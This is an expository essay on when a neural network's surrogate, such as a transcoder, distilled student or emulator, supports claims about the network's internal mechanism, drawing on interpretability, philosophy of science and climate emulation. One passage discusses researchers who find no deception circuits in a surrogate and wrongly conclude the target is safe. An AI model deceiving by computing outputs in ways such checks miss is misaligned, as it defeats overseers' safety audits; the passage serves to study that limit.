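# When a Faithful Surrogate of a Neural Network Supports Claims About the Network's Mechanism

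## What a surrogate is and what a claim about mechanism says

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the program does well at some task. Nobody writes down the steps by which a trained network reaches its answers, and the weights are hard to read because a large language model has billions of them. Researchers often build a second model, called a surrogate, that imitates the network and is easier to work with, and study that instead. The network that the surrogate imitates, and about which researchers want to draw conclusions, is called the target network.

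Engineers also use surrogates, usually because a full simulation takes too long to run and they can get the same answer from an approximation in a second. Researchers who study neural networks often want a surrogate to help explain the target instead. They examine how the surrogate gets from input to output and conclude that the target works in the same way. That conclusion is a claim about the target's mechanism.

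### How a network turns inputs into outputs

A network takes numbers as input, so a sentence or an image must first be converted into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a series of layers. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to each total. The results are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as input. The last layer produces the output, such as a probability for each word that might come next in a text. The AI company Anthropic (2025) describes this process as a series of transformations spread across many small computational units, or artificial neurons.

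A common choice for the fixed function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Without the bend at zero, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because multiplying and adding repeatedly is equivalent to multiplying and adding once.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a small network in which one input x feeds three units. Two of them compute ReLU(x), and the third passes x along unchanged. The output unit subtracts the second value from the first and adds the third. The first two always cancel, so the network returns x. Setting both to zero doesn't change the output, but setting only the first to zero makes the network return 0 for every input between 0 and 1. The one-line model "return x" therefore imitates the network perfectly but leaves out two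 active units that individually affect the output.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have a residual stream. This is a shared list of numbers, and each layer adds its result to the list instead of replacing it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) points out that the stream at any point is a sum of what the earlier branches of the network contributed. A late layer can therefore use what a very early one added.

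### Four kinds of surrogate

*Global surrogates*, a chapter in a Packt machine-learning handbook, rightly calls "surrogate model" an overloaded term. At least four practices go by that name or fit it.

The most familiar method is to run the target network on many inputs, record its outputs, and fit a simple model, such as a decision tree or a linear formula, that predicts them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Global Surrogates* lists ridge regression, which is a linear formula with a penalty on large coefficients, and RuleFit, which combines if-then rules. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) notes that such explanations need only black-box access, meaning the ability to send in queries and read the replies. This makes the method easy to apply to almost anything. But because the fitting uses nothing from inside the target, any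 claim that the surrogate resembles the target internally needs separate evidence.

A surrogate that replaces only some of the network's internal parts stays closer to the target. The researcher swaps a layer for a more readable component trained to produce the same output from the same input, and leaves the rest of the network in place. Transcoders are the main example. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports training them on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

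Sometimes the surrogate is another neural network, which may be no easier to interpret than the original. Packt describes a researcher who has a model's predictions but no access to the model itself, and who approximates it with a second black box. Distillation, which trains one network on another's outputs, can also produce such surrogates, although the Alan Turing Institute groups it with the simple models.

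Finally, a researcher can write the surrogate by hand. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) treats an interpretation of a network as a program in a human-readable language, to be compared with the network, which is itself a program in a much less readable language. A researcher can also put such an algorithm back into a network. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes how Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI traced the units that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, inferred an algorithm from the connections between them, and built that algorithm into a new network from scratch.

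The first test for all four kinds is output fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target network's on a stated set of inputs. The set must be stated because a surrogate can match perfectly on one set and badly on another. Papers also measure closeness differently. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* requires the two outputs to be equal with high probability when the inputs come from a given distribution. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead sets a maximum error across all the inputs of a task.

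### One sum, two procedures

Suppose a program takes a whole number n and returns 1 + 2 + … + n. It could add the numbers one by one, so that for n = 4 the running total goes 0, 1, 3, 6, 10. Or it could compute n(n+1)/2, which for n = 4 means 4 + 1 = 5, then 4 × 5 = 20, then 20/2 = 10.

We can prove that the answers agree for every n by writing the sum forwards and, underneath, backwards. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together total n(n+1), and one row is half of that.

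As a surrogate for the loop, the formula has perfect output fidelity because the two give the same result for every n. But they compute that result in very different ways. When n is 4, the loop's running total passes through 1, 3 and 6, while the formula's intermediate values are 5 and 20, which the loop never holds as totals. The loop also needs more additions as n grows, while the formula always takes three operations.

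Real software contains both versions. In *When compilers surprise you*, Godbolt (2025) gave a short function to two compilers, which are programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The function sums the integers below a given value v, so the right answer is v(v−1)/2. GCC kept the loop but added two numbers on each pass. Clang replaced the loop with a few instructions, including a multiplication. Godbolt has worked with compilers for more than twenty years, but he could not see at first what Clang's instructions did, and he needed several lines of algebra to get from them to the formula.

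The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to describe a system that processes information. The computational level describes what the system computes. The loop and the formula are the same at this level, since both return the sum of the first n whole numbers. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its quantities and what steps it takes, and here the loop and the formula differ. The implementation level describes the physical or numerical parts that carry out the steps. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it may use decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and if it uses decimal, it adds the last digits first and carries. At the implementation level, it may be a mechanical device or a silicon chip.

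GCC's version is harder to classify. It holds only about half of the totals that the plain loop holds, and one could call it either a different algorithm or a different implementation of the same one.

The implementation level of a neural network is fully accessible, since anyone with the weights can list every multiplication. Researchers lack the algorithmic level, and they cannot supply it by calling the multiplications themselves the algorithm, which Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, consider trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* makes the same point formally, noting that a network always qualifies as an interpretation of itself, but a useless one. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proposes a test of size. Given a function f that sets the size limit, a program P has a succinct algorithm if it implements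 some algorithm A with size(A) ≤ f(size(P)). The formula for the sum passes easily, but some networks may have no description that passes.

A mechanism consists of a system's intermediate states and the causal steps by which they turn inputs into outputs. Philosophers of science define the word similarly. Stuart Glennan, quoted by Rabiza, describes a complex system that produces a behaviour "by the interaction of a number of parts according to direct causal laws". In the loop, the states are the running total and the next number, and the step adds that number to the total.

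Because the steps are causal, a claim about mechanism implies something about what would happen if someone changed a state. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal state. If we stop the loop for n = 4 just after it has added 2, when the total is 3, and change the total to 13, the loop goes on to add 3 and 4 and returns 20, which is ten too many. The formula has no running total. Its nearest equivalent is the product, 20, and adding ten to that gives a final answer of 15, which is only five too many. In networks, a standard intervention is activation patching, which Wu and colleagues describe as freezing one activation at the value it takes on a different input while the other activations respond freely.

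Sensitivity is how much an output changes for a small change in one input. If n can be any number, not just a whole one, the formula has a slope of n + ½, which is 4.5 at n = 4. A loop that adds whole numbers up to n returns 10 for every n from 4 up to just short of 5, so its sensitivity between those points is zero. At n = 4.1, the formula gives 10.455 and the loop still gives 10. Two programs that agree on every whole number can therefore have quite different sensitivities. A network with many inputs and outputs has one sensitivity for each input-output pair, and the table of all of them is the Jacobian.

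### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, name the two kinds of agreement. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness when it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness when its steps also match the network's internal mechanism. Their formal definition of explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation's intermediate activations at each layer to closely match the network's over some distribution of inputs. They place this property at Marr's algorithmic level and state that matching outputs are not enough if the underlying algorithms differ. Explanatory faithfulness is also called mechanistic faithfulness, for instance on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

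A network might add one number per layer, so that for n = 4 its successive layers hold 1, 3, 6 and 10. The formula n(n + 1)/2 is exactly faithful to this network's behaviour, but it is wrong as an account of how the network works, because its second step gives 20 while the network's second layer holds 3.

Cognitive scientists met this problem earlier. They call two programs weakly equivalent if they share inputs and outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also share a procedure. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* concludes that evidence such as processing times and verbal reports cannot decide between rival computational models of the mind unless the kinds of state in the models correspond to kinds of state in the brain. For example, the loop slows down as n grows, but a formula with a built-in delay would produce the same timings, so timing alone cannot distinguish them. Researchers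 who work on neural networks are better off because they can read any activation exactly and change it.

A weakness of comparing layer by layer is that the designers chose the layers. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) points out that a layer's boundaries may not match those of a unit of computation. Designers can flatten a computation that spans several layers, or spread one out. A network that added two numbers per layer, in GCC's manner, would fail a strict layer-by-layer comparison with the plain loop, though many people would accept the loop as a fair account of it. Gauderis and colleagues propose a condition called compositional faithfulness, which requires an explanation to contain enough detail to reconstruct, within a chosen tolerance, what each component it covers does. The researcher may then pick components that cut across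 layers, but must defend that choice.

In much of the literature, "faithfulness" on its own means the behavioural kind. In circuit discovery, the search for a subset of a network's connections that carries out a task, it is a ratio. Wu and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The books on the table" and "The book on the table". The measure is the probability that the model gives to singular verbs minus the probability it gives to plural ones. Switching from the first prompt to the second raises this difference by Q. When every connection outside the circuit is frozen at its value for the first prompt, the same switch raises it by Q′. The circuit's faithfulness is Q′/Q, and 1 is the best score. If the full model's difference rises by 0.8 and the circuit's by 0.72, the circuit scores 0.9. Computing the ratio requires an intervention inside the network, but the ratio compares only outputs.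 *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that such scores can rank a worse circuit above a better one, even when both are the same size and were found by the same method.

### What a surrogate may have to support

People use surrogates to support claims of very different strength. The summing program and the choice of a verb after "The book on the table" provide an example of each.

1. What the network will output. The program returns 10 for n = 4, or the language model completes the sentence grammatically. High output fidelity on the relevant inputs is direct evidence for a claim like this.

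2. Which inputs the output depends on. The verb follows "book" and ignores "table". Ordinary inputs may leave this open, because some inputs always vary together. Give the summing program both n and the written-out list 1, 2, …, n. A loop that reads the list and a formula that reads only n will agree every time, until someone replaces the 3 in the list with 30. Vidal and Ferry regard the situation as common in practice: many models predict almost equally well while relying on different features of the data.

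3. What intermediate states the network has. The loop holds a total of 3 after its second addition. He and colleagues give the example of a set of neurons that encode whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. No amount of output data can establish a claim of this kind, as the loop and the formula show.

4. What procedure the network follows. In another example from He and colleagues, the model first locates the subject, then identifies its number, then finds the verb form to match. This goes further than a list of states, since different steps can lead through the same ones. A program might reach 1, 3, 6 and 10 by adding the next number to the last total, or by working out k(k+1)/2 afresh for each k up to 4. Overwrite the 3 with 13, and the first program returns 20 while the second still returns 10.

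## The view that accurate prediction is enough

On one view, claims about a network's states and procedure need no evidence beyond a surrogate's accurate predictions. If the surrogate predicts the network well enough, then on this view asking whether the two follow the same steps is not useful.

### The practical case

Gabriel Goh gave one version of this standard while working on interpretability at OpenAI. A colleague hoped to turn neural networks into something like readable computer code. When a reader asked what it would mean for such code to be faithful, Goh answered that a readable network should work as a drop-in replacement for the original, "with no impact on final accuracy". The outputs need not match to the last digit, and rounding in computer arithmetic makes such a match nearly impossible anyway. Researchers may round the weights and delete those that don't affect accuracy.

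Such a replacement is attractive because anyone who has it can switch the original off. The mechanism they have read is then the one in use, and how the old network worked no longer matters much. Most surrogates don't offer this benefit, because researchers study the surrogate but keep using the target network. Goh did not defend such surrogates and said that readable approximations of a network were of no interest. The replacement Goh had in mind was closer to the original network with its weights tidied up.

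A version of this view that does cover separate surrogates came up in the discussion of a study of cross-layer transcoders, which are transcoders trained together so that each can write to several later layers. In the study, one such transcoder matched a toy network's outputs perfectly while skipping one of the network's steps. A commenter replied that faithfulness "is really about OOD generalization", where OOD (out-of-distribution) inputs are those unlike the ones used to build the surrogate. For this commenter, a wrong account of a network's steps matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on such inputs. This standard is demanding, but it is easier to apply than comparing steps, which requires first deciding which part of the surrogate corresponds to which part of the network.

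Some published measures of faithfulness rest on outputs too. For Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, an explanation is completely faithful if a surrogate can reproduce the model's output from it on every input. The explanations they study list concepts, such as parts of objects, that a method finds in an image classifier's activations, with a weight for each. Their measure is

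Faith = ∫ d(φ(X), s(E(X))) dX

where φ(X) is the classifier's output for the image X, E(X) is the explanation, s is the surrogate that turns the explanation back into an output, and d measures the gap between the two outputs. In words, they describe a faithful explanation as one that represents the model's internal computation, but the formula compares only outputs.

Kumar and Ahuja also show how a surrogate can get a good score too easily. Two earlier measures let the surrogate rebuild the classifier's activations from the explanation, then ran the rest of the original classifier on them. Kumar and Ahuja tested these measures by making the concepts increasingly random, which should lower the score, and both measures failed. They instead allow the surrogate to be only a simple weighted sum, because they take it to represent the calculation a human reader has to do.

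### Surrogative reasoning

Philosophers of science have long defended surrogative reasoning, which is learning about one thing by studying another that is quite unlike it. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez adopts the condition that a model must represent its target in a way that lets people draw conclusions about the target by investigating the model. He takes this condition from Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, who follow Chris Swoyer. The model can still be false in many respects. The ideal gas model treats molecules as infinitely small and never colliding, yet physicists use it to explain why gases obey Boyle's law.

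Páez compares such toy models with the simplest surrogates in machine learning, short rule lists and small decision trees. In one of Páez's examples, Bastani and colleagues extracted a single decision tree from a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many trees. The forest classified patients as being at high or low risk of type II diabetes. The single tree predicted less well than the forest, but people could use it to work out which groups of patients were at risk, and they answered more questions about this correctly with the tree than with a rule list.

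Páez concedes that a toy surrogate gives understanding only at Marr's computational level and carries no information about the algorithm. One reason is that the fitting methods can return many equally accurate surrogates with different features and weights, so accuracy does not show which one resembles the target. Páez therefore argues that a surrogate is valuable for what it lets its users do with the target, such as finding a change that would alter an automated decision about them. This is a good defence of using surrogates, but in making it Páez gives up the inference from a surrogate to the target's mechanism.

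Emily Sullivan's account of deep networks looks more promising for someone who wants to keep that inference. Sullivan argued in 2023 that networks represent things in the world much as highly idealized toy models do. On this account, a model can represent something it does not closely resemble, because representation depends on how people interpret and use the model. If that is right, a surrogate might represent a network without sharing its structure.

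Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, agrees about idealization but thinks the comparison overlooks how people learn from a toy model, which is by dividing it into parts and letting each part stand for something in the target. Scientists who predict with a generic deep network just take its output and infer a claim about the target, which Kieval calls the "bare form" of surrogative inference. Kareem Khalifa and colleagues list five entitlements that a scientific community must secure before such an inference counts as justified. One is characterization, which means interpreting the model's elements in light of what is known about the target, and Kieval finds it missing here. Mauricio Suárez's more permissive theory might accept the bare form, but Kieval worries that "representation" would then cover any inference from one thing to another.

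Sullivan and Kieval write about networks as models of the world, whereas a surrogate models a network, but the distinction still applies. If the tree predicts high risk, a good record of agreement is enough to infer that the forest will too. But inferring that the forest checks age first because the tree does requires something in the forest that the tree's first check represents, and agreement between outputs cannot establish that, however extensive it is.

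### A linear surrogate for insurance costs

Even for predictions, a high fidelity score can promise less than it seems to. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, takes a network f that outputs a single number, finds the linear function g closest to it in average squared error, and defines the network's linearity score as

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

The linearity score is an R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. A score of 1 means a linear formula reproduces the network exactly. As a sanity check, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy values of x·sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. The network fitted the curve well, with an R² of 0.98. Its linearity score was −0.01, as expected, since no straight line follows that curve.

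On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the score was 0.9186, so the surrogate missed only about 8% of the variation in the network's outputs. But the surrogate predicted the actual costs less accurately than a linear model fitted directly to the data. Its R² was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the linear model and 0.87 for the network.

Part of this result was inevitable, because least squares finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on the data it is fitted to. A linear surrogate fitted to something else can at best tie with it on that data. The network's whole advantage over the simple formula was 0.09 in R², and an 8% gap in fidelity could erase most or all of an advantage that size.

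Eshbaugh then trained a network on California house values, using the middle 80% of the income range, and tested it on the extremes as well. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle and among the richest tenth, so it was no guide to which model to trust in each group. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle, but 0.086 smaller among the richest, because the network did much worse there.

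These results show a loss of predictive structure. They do not support conclusions about mechanism, because Eshbaugh treats each network as a black box and does not compare its steps with the surrogate's. They also do not refute Goh's version of the prediction view. Replacing the network with the insurance surrogate would have reduced R² from 0.87 to 0.67, so the surrogate would have failed Goh's test.

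### Students and their teachers

A surrogate that closely matches its target's outputs but differs internally would be a harder case for the view. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) treats agreement on predictions as the weakest of three tests. The other two are agreement on which inputs matter and agreement on internal mechanisms. Researchers can test for agreement on mechanisms when the surrogate is itself a network, a "student" trained to imitate a "teacher", because they can examine the internals of both.

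The cleanest experiment is in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (Beiser, Martinelli et al., 2025). The teacher network had one hidden layer of 512 neurons and was trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. The researchers trained student networks only on the teacher's outputs, giving each student four times as many hidden neurons as the teacher. They then merged each student's redundant neurons and compared the result with the teacher neuron by neuron, using cosine distance, which is 0 when two neurons weight their inputs in the same proportions and 1 when their weights are at right angles.

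With the 60,000 digits as queries, the students' mean squared error on those digits fell to about 0.0001. The average distance between matched neurons was still 0.715, roughly what two vectors 73 degrees apart would give. By output fidelity on the digits these were excellent surrogates, and their hidden neurons had little to do with the teacher's. Other sets of queries did better, to very different degrees:

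| Queries sent to the teacher | Number | Average distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 0.715 | 0.903 |
| Digits and rotated digits | 180,000 | 0.0175 | 0.870 |
| Collages of nine digit images | 180,000 | 0.0053 | 0.577 |
| Digits, with and without one-sided noise | 180,000 | 0.000000025 | 0.00000033 |

One-sided noise either raises every pixel or lowers every pixel, by random amounts. Ordinary noise, which raises some pixels and lowers others, failed. Beiser and colleagues think its effects largely cancel over an image's 784 pixels, so the total input to each of the teacher's neurons hardly changes and the outputs provide little information about the teacher. With the rotated digits, most neurons closely matched their originals, but at least one was almost at right angles to its original, so a good average can hide a badly recovered neuron.

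Language models are harder to compare because nobody can match them neuron by neuron in this way. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 1 billion as the student. The task was to read which object is in which box and then name what a given box contains. Earlier work had traced the teacher's ability to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between words. With all its other heads disabled, the teacher still scored 0.81, compared with 0.85 when intact.

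Training on the teacher's answers alone raised the student's accuracy from 0.68 to 0.75. With only its corresponding heads active, the student's accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.66, so nearly all of the improvement depended on other components. Wadhwa and colleagues then trained only those heads, both to respond like the teacher's heads and to give the teacher's answers. Accuracy was then 0.77 for the full student and 0.73 with only those heads active. They had paired the heads by how much accuracy fell when each was disabled, which is a rough guide, and the student never fully matched the teacher's outputs. The experiment suggests that imitation can improve answers without transferring the procedure, but it is weaker evidence than the digit networks.

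Two studies of DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student of the twelve-layer GPT-2, found more in common between student and teacher. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, gave both models sequences such as 1, 2, 3, 4 scattered among other words and asked for the next number. Both models had heads that detect the numbers, heads that carry them forward and heads that attend to the last one to find its successor, but the student depended on them far more. Disabling these heads in turn reduced the teacher's preference for the right answer by 33%, 42% and 35%, and the student's by 88%, 73% and 78%. One of the teacher's heads had no counterpart in the student, and one student component performed the functions of two teacher components.

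*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) tested the teacher and student models on sentences containing phrases such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which must be completed with a number greater than 32. The teacher was right 94.0% of the time and the student 87.3%. A head in the teacher's tenth layer that attends to the starting year had a close match in the student's fifth layer, and their attention patterns correlated at 0.945. The study did not trace the whole path from the year to the answer, so the match covers only part of the procedure. On a second task, working out who receives a gift, the student scored 35.2% against the teacher's 94.8%, and the heads responsible in the teacher had no working equivalent in the student. The student's failure on this task is visible in its outputs, so it does not show a hidden difference.

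DistilGPT-2 started with copies of every other layer of GPT-2 and was then trained to imitate GPT-2, so some of the resemblance is inherited. We therefore can't use it to determine how much a surrogate would learn about its target's mechanism from outputs alone.

### Whether faithfulness is just generalization

Defenders of prediction can find support in the digit experiment. Beiser and colleagues also tested their students on FashionMNIST, a set of images of clothing. The students trained on plain digits had an error of about 5 on these images, about 50,000 times their error on the digits. This showed that something was wrong without anyone having to examine the students' internals. The commenter on the transcoder study had proposed the same kind of test, in which the toy network would be given inputs other than the +1s and −1s it was built for.

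Theory also partly supports this view. Şimşek and colleagues studied teacher and student networks that each have one hidden layer and the same fixed function in every neuron. They showed that if the student matches the teacher on every possible input, its neurons must be copies of the teacher's, apart from changes that don't affect the output, such as reordering, and surplus neurons that contribute nothing. Perfect prediction therefore determines the mechanism in these networks. The result does not cover a decision tree that imitates a network, or a six-layer model that imitates a twelve-layer one.

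Georg Lange, one of the researchers behind the transcoder study, answered the commenter with an example from arithmetic. Suppose two models have learned to multiply any two numbers perfectly. To multiply 23 by 14, one adds 23 fourteen times, and the other uses long multiplication. The two models give the same answer on every input, including unfamiliar ones. Lange agreed that a faithful surrogate should also behave like its target on new data, but concluded that faithfulness means more than that.

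The commenter declined to argue about definitions and repeated that only wrong predictions mattered. Both sides accepted the arithmetic but disagreed about whether anyone needs to know which procedure a model uses once its answers are certain to be right.

In practice the answers are rarely certain, which is often why people look inside a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, gives the example of researchers who search a surrogate for circuits that produce deception, find none, and want to declare the target safe. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the target may compute the same outputs in another way. A surrogate that matched the target on every input would also match it on the inputs where the target deceives, but the researchers would have to test those inputs to know that the match held, and if they could list them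 they could check the target directly. The review suggests looking for a theorem that limits how far a surrogate's internal computation can differ from its target's at a given level of accuracy. Lange's two multipliers show that such a theorem could not rest on outputs alone. It would also have to restrict the kinds of model the surrogate and target can be, as Şimşek and colleagues' result does.

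## The view from climate and engineering emulators: validate for a stated purpose

Climate scientists and engineers have long had to decide when one model can stand in for another. Their target is usually a simulator, a program that computes a physical system's behavior from equations that people wrote down, and they call the surrogate an emulator. They usually state what they want to use an emulator for and test it for that use, rather than asking whether it is faithful in general.

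Climate scientists and engineers build emulators because simulators are slow. Estimating a projection's uncertainty may take thousands of runs with slightly different inputs, and each run of a climate model needs a great deal of computing time. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, give storage as a second reason. The simulations in CMIP6, an international collection of climate model results, take up more than 16 petabytes, and an emulator could generate the data someone needs on demand.

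### Gaussian process emulators

Statisticians have built emulators since the 1980s, mostly from Gaussian processes. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, explain the method. The researcher has the simulator's code but can't tell what it will return for a new input without running it, so the output counts as an uncertain quantity. A Gaussian process puts a normal distribution on the output at every input and specifies how the outputs at different inputs are correlated. Bastos and O'Hagan use the correlation

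C(x, x′) = exp{−Σₖ ((xₖ − x′ₖ)/ψₖ)²}

where xₖ is the k-th input and ψₖ is its correlation length. The longer that length, the further the input can move before the old output stops being a guide to the new one.

The researcher then runs the simulator at a few chosen inputs and updates the distributions. The prediction at a new input x becomes

m(x) = h(x)ᵀβ̂ + t(x)ᵀA⁻¹(y − Hβ̂)

The first term is a simple trend, such as a straight line, fitted to the runs. In the second term, y − Hβ̂ lists how far each run's output lay from the trend, t(x) holds the correlations between x and the inputs already run, and A holds the correlations among those inputs. The emulator starts from the trend and adjusts it towards the results of nearby runs.

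For example, an emulator might have one input, no trend, a correlation length of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 1, and be fitted to a single run that returned 2 at x = 0. At x = 0, the emulator returns exactly 2 with no uncertainty. At x = 0.5, the correlation with that run is e^(−0.25), or about 0.78, so the emulator predicts 0.78 × 2 ≈ 1.56, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.78²) ≈ 0.63. At x = 2, the correlation is 0.02, so the prediction falls to 0.04 and the standard deviation rises to almost 1.

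Two simulators that solved different equations but returned the same values at the chosen inputs would get the same emulator.

### Errors that pass one at a time

To test an emulator, Bastos and O'Hagan run the simulator at new inputs and compare. They insist that these inputs cover the whole region in which people will use the emulator. For each new run i they compute a standardized error,

Dᵢ = (yᵢ* − E[η(xᵢ*) | y]) / √V[η(xᵢ*) | y]

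where yᵢ* is the simulator's output, and E and V are the emulator's prediction and variance for it, given the training runs y. A value above 2 or below −2 is a warning. So is a pattern of very small errors, because it suggests that the emulator overstates its uncertainty.

Checking the errors singly can miss a fault in how they go together. Suppose that two test inputs lie so close that their errors should have a correlation of 0.9. Errors of +1 and −1 standard deviations look harmless, but they should almost never occur as a pair. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

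D_MD = (y* − E)ᵀ V⁻¹ (y* − E)

Here y* is the vector of simulator outputs, E is the vector of emulator predictions, and V is the emulator's covariance matrix. The distance is 20 for errors of +1 and −1, and about 1 for errors of +1 and +1. If the emulator's assumptions hold, the distance follows a rescaled F distribution whose mean is the number of test runs, here 2.

Bastos and O'Hagan tried this on an artificial simulator with two inputs, using 20 runs for training and 25 for testing. Of the 25 test outputs, 23 fell within the emulator's 95% intervals, and the squared standardized errors added up to 24.4, against an expected 25. By these measures the emulator was good, but its Mahalanobis distance was 70.4, against an expected 25 with a standard deviation of 12.4. The emulator did worst at low values of the first input, where it had too few training runs and overestimated how smoothly the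 output changed. After Bastos and O'Hagan added the test runs and five more to the training set, a fresh test gave a distance that was still too high but much closer to the expected value.

Most scores for surrogates of neural networks, such as accuracy or average error, also assess each output separately, so they could miss the same kind of fault.

### The simulator's own error

An emulator can match its simulator perfectly and still mispredict the world, because the simulator is wrong too. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, gave the standard way to handle this. In a common form, their model of a measurement is

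y(x) = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where f is the simulator, θ stands for physical constants that the researcher must estimate, ε is measurement noise, and δ is the discrepancy, the part of reality that the simulator misses even with the best constants.

The extra term, δ, makes it harder to learn the constants. Suppose the simulator computes θx and the measurements follow 2x. Then θ = 2 with no discrepancy fits perfectly, and so does θ = 1 with a discrepancy of x. Prior assumptions about δ may favour one of these fits, but the measurements are equally consistent with both. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) cites examples by Tuo and Wu in which the method gives unreasonable values for the constants, although its predictions of the physical system are more robust. That is acceptable for engineers who want only predictions. If they want θ itself, say because it is the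 friction in a real bearing, good predictions don't show that they have found it.

### What a match with data leaves open

The best-known warning against inferring too much from a model's match with data came from the earth sciences. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) objected to how modellers and government agencies described models of groundwater and nuclear waste. The US Department of Energy, for instance, defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

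Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can show this for a natural system, because such a system is open. A groundwater model depends on rock properties that no one has fully sampled and on many assumptions about what can be left out, and any of these may be at fault when a prediction fails. A successful prediction doesn't show that the model is true either, because several models can give the same output, and two mistaken assumptions can cancel without anyone being able to tell. Concluding that the model is true because its predictions succeed is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it must be raining because someone who planned to stay home if it rained is at home.

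They also criticize a common routine in which modellers tune a model on half of the data, "verify" it on the other half, and tune it again when the second half fits badly. Such a fit has what they call "forced empirical adequacy", and it may not last. They cite a review of five studies that checked old groundwater predictions against what had happened, and none of the models had predicted accurately. They argue that agreement with data can confirm a model to some degree, and more so when the observations are numerous and varied.

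Climate science has a clear case of errors that can cancel. The following version is deliberately simplified. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, and aerosols, which are small airborne particles, mostly cool it. Write

warming = S × (G − A)

where G is the heating from greenhouse gases and A the cooling from aerosols, both in watts per square metre, and S is the sensitivity, the number of degrees of warming for each watt. Let G be 3 and let the observed warming be 1 degree.

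| | S | A | Net heating, G − A | Warming | Warming without aerosols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both models reproduce the record exactly, as does any other pair with S = 1/(3 − A). At least one of them has both numbers wrong. The error matters only when the models are used to predict what happens as the air gets cleaner, because one then gives twice the warming of the other. A separate measurement of A would determine S, but a longer temperature record would not if greenhouse gases and aerosols stayed constant.

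Real climate models have shown this pattern. Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, compared a wide range of models and found that the total human-caused heating they used differed by a factor of two, the same factor as between the two rows of the table. Models with less heating tended to have higher sensitivity. Much of the spread in heating came from aerosols, whose assumed effect varied threefold. Agreement with twentieth-century warming was therefore weak evidence that a model had the right sensitivity, though this doesn't prove that anyone adjusted a model to fit the record.

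Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, give a design rule for climate models that use AI. Influences such as greenhouse gases and aerosols must enter the model explicitly enough for a researcher to change one while holding the others fixed. An emulator that received only the difference G − A could match every run of either model in the table, but no one could use it to determine what aerosols contributed.

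### Adequacy for purpose

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, Parker points out, so it makes little sense to gather evidence that the model as a whole is true. Parker thinks that even speaking of confirming a model, as Oreskes and colleagues still do, invites misplaced trust, because a good record on one task can then lead people to rely on the model for another.

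Parker defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it then achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. For example, a storm-surge model might be adequate for forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center who want to know whether the sea will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. Adequacy depends on the users, their method and the circumstances as well as the model and its target. The same model could fail if forecasters estimated the starting conditions differently and a simplification in the model amplified the errors in their estimates.

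On this view, errors that cancel are acceptable for some purposes. Both models in the table are adequate for reproducing the observed degree of warming. But Parker notes that a purpose can include a condition on how the user reaches the result. For example, the purpose may be to predict an event "for roughly the right reasons", which means taking account of the main factors that produce it. At most one of the two models meets that condition.

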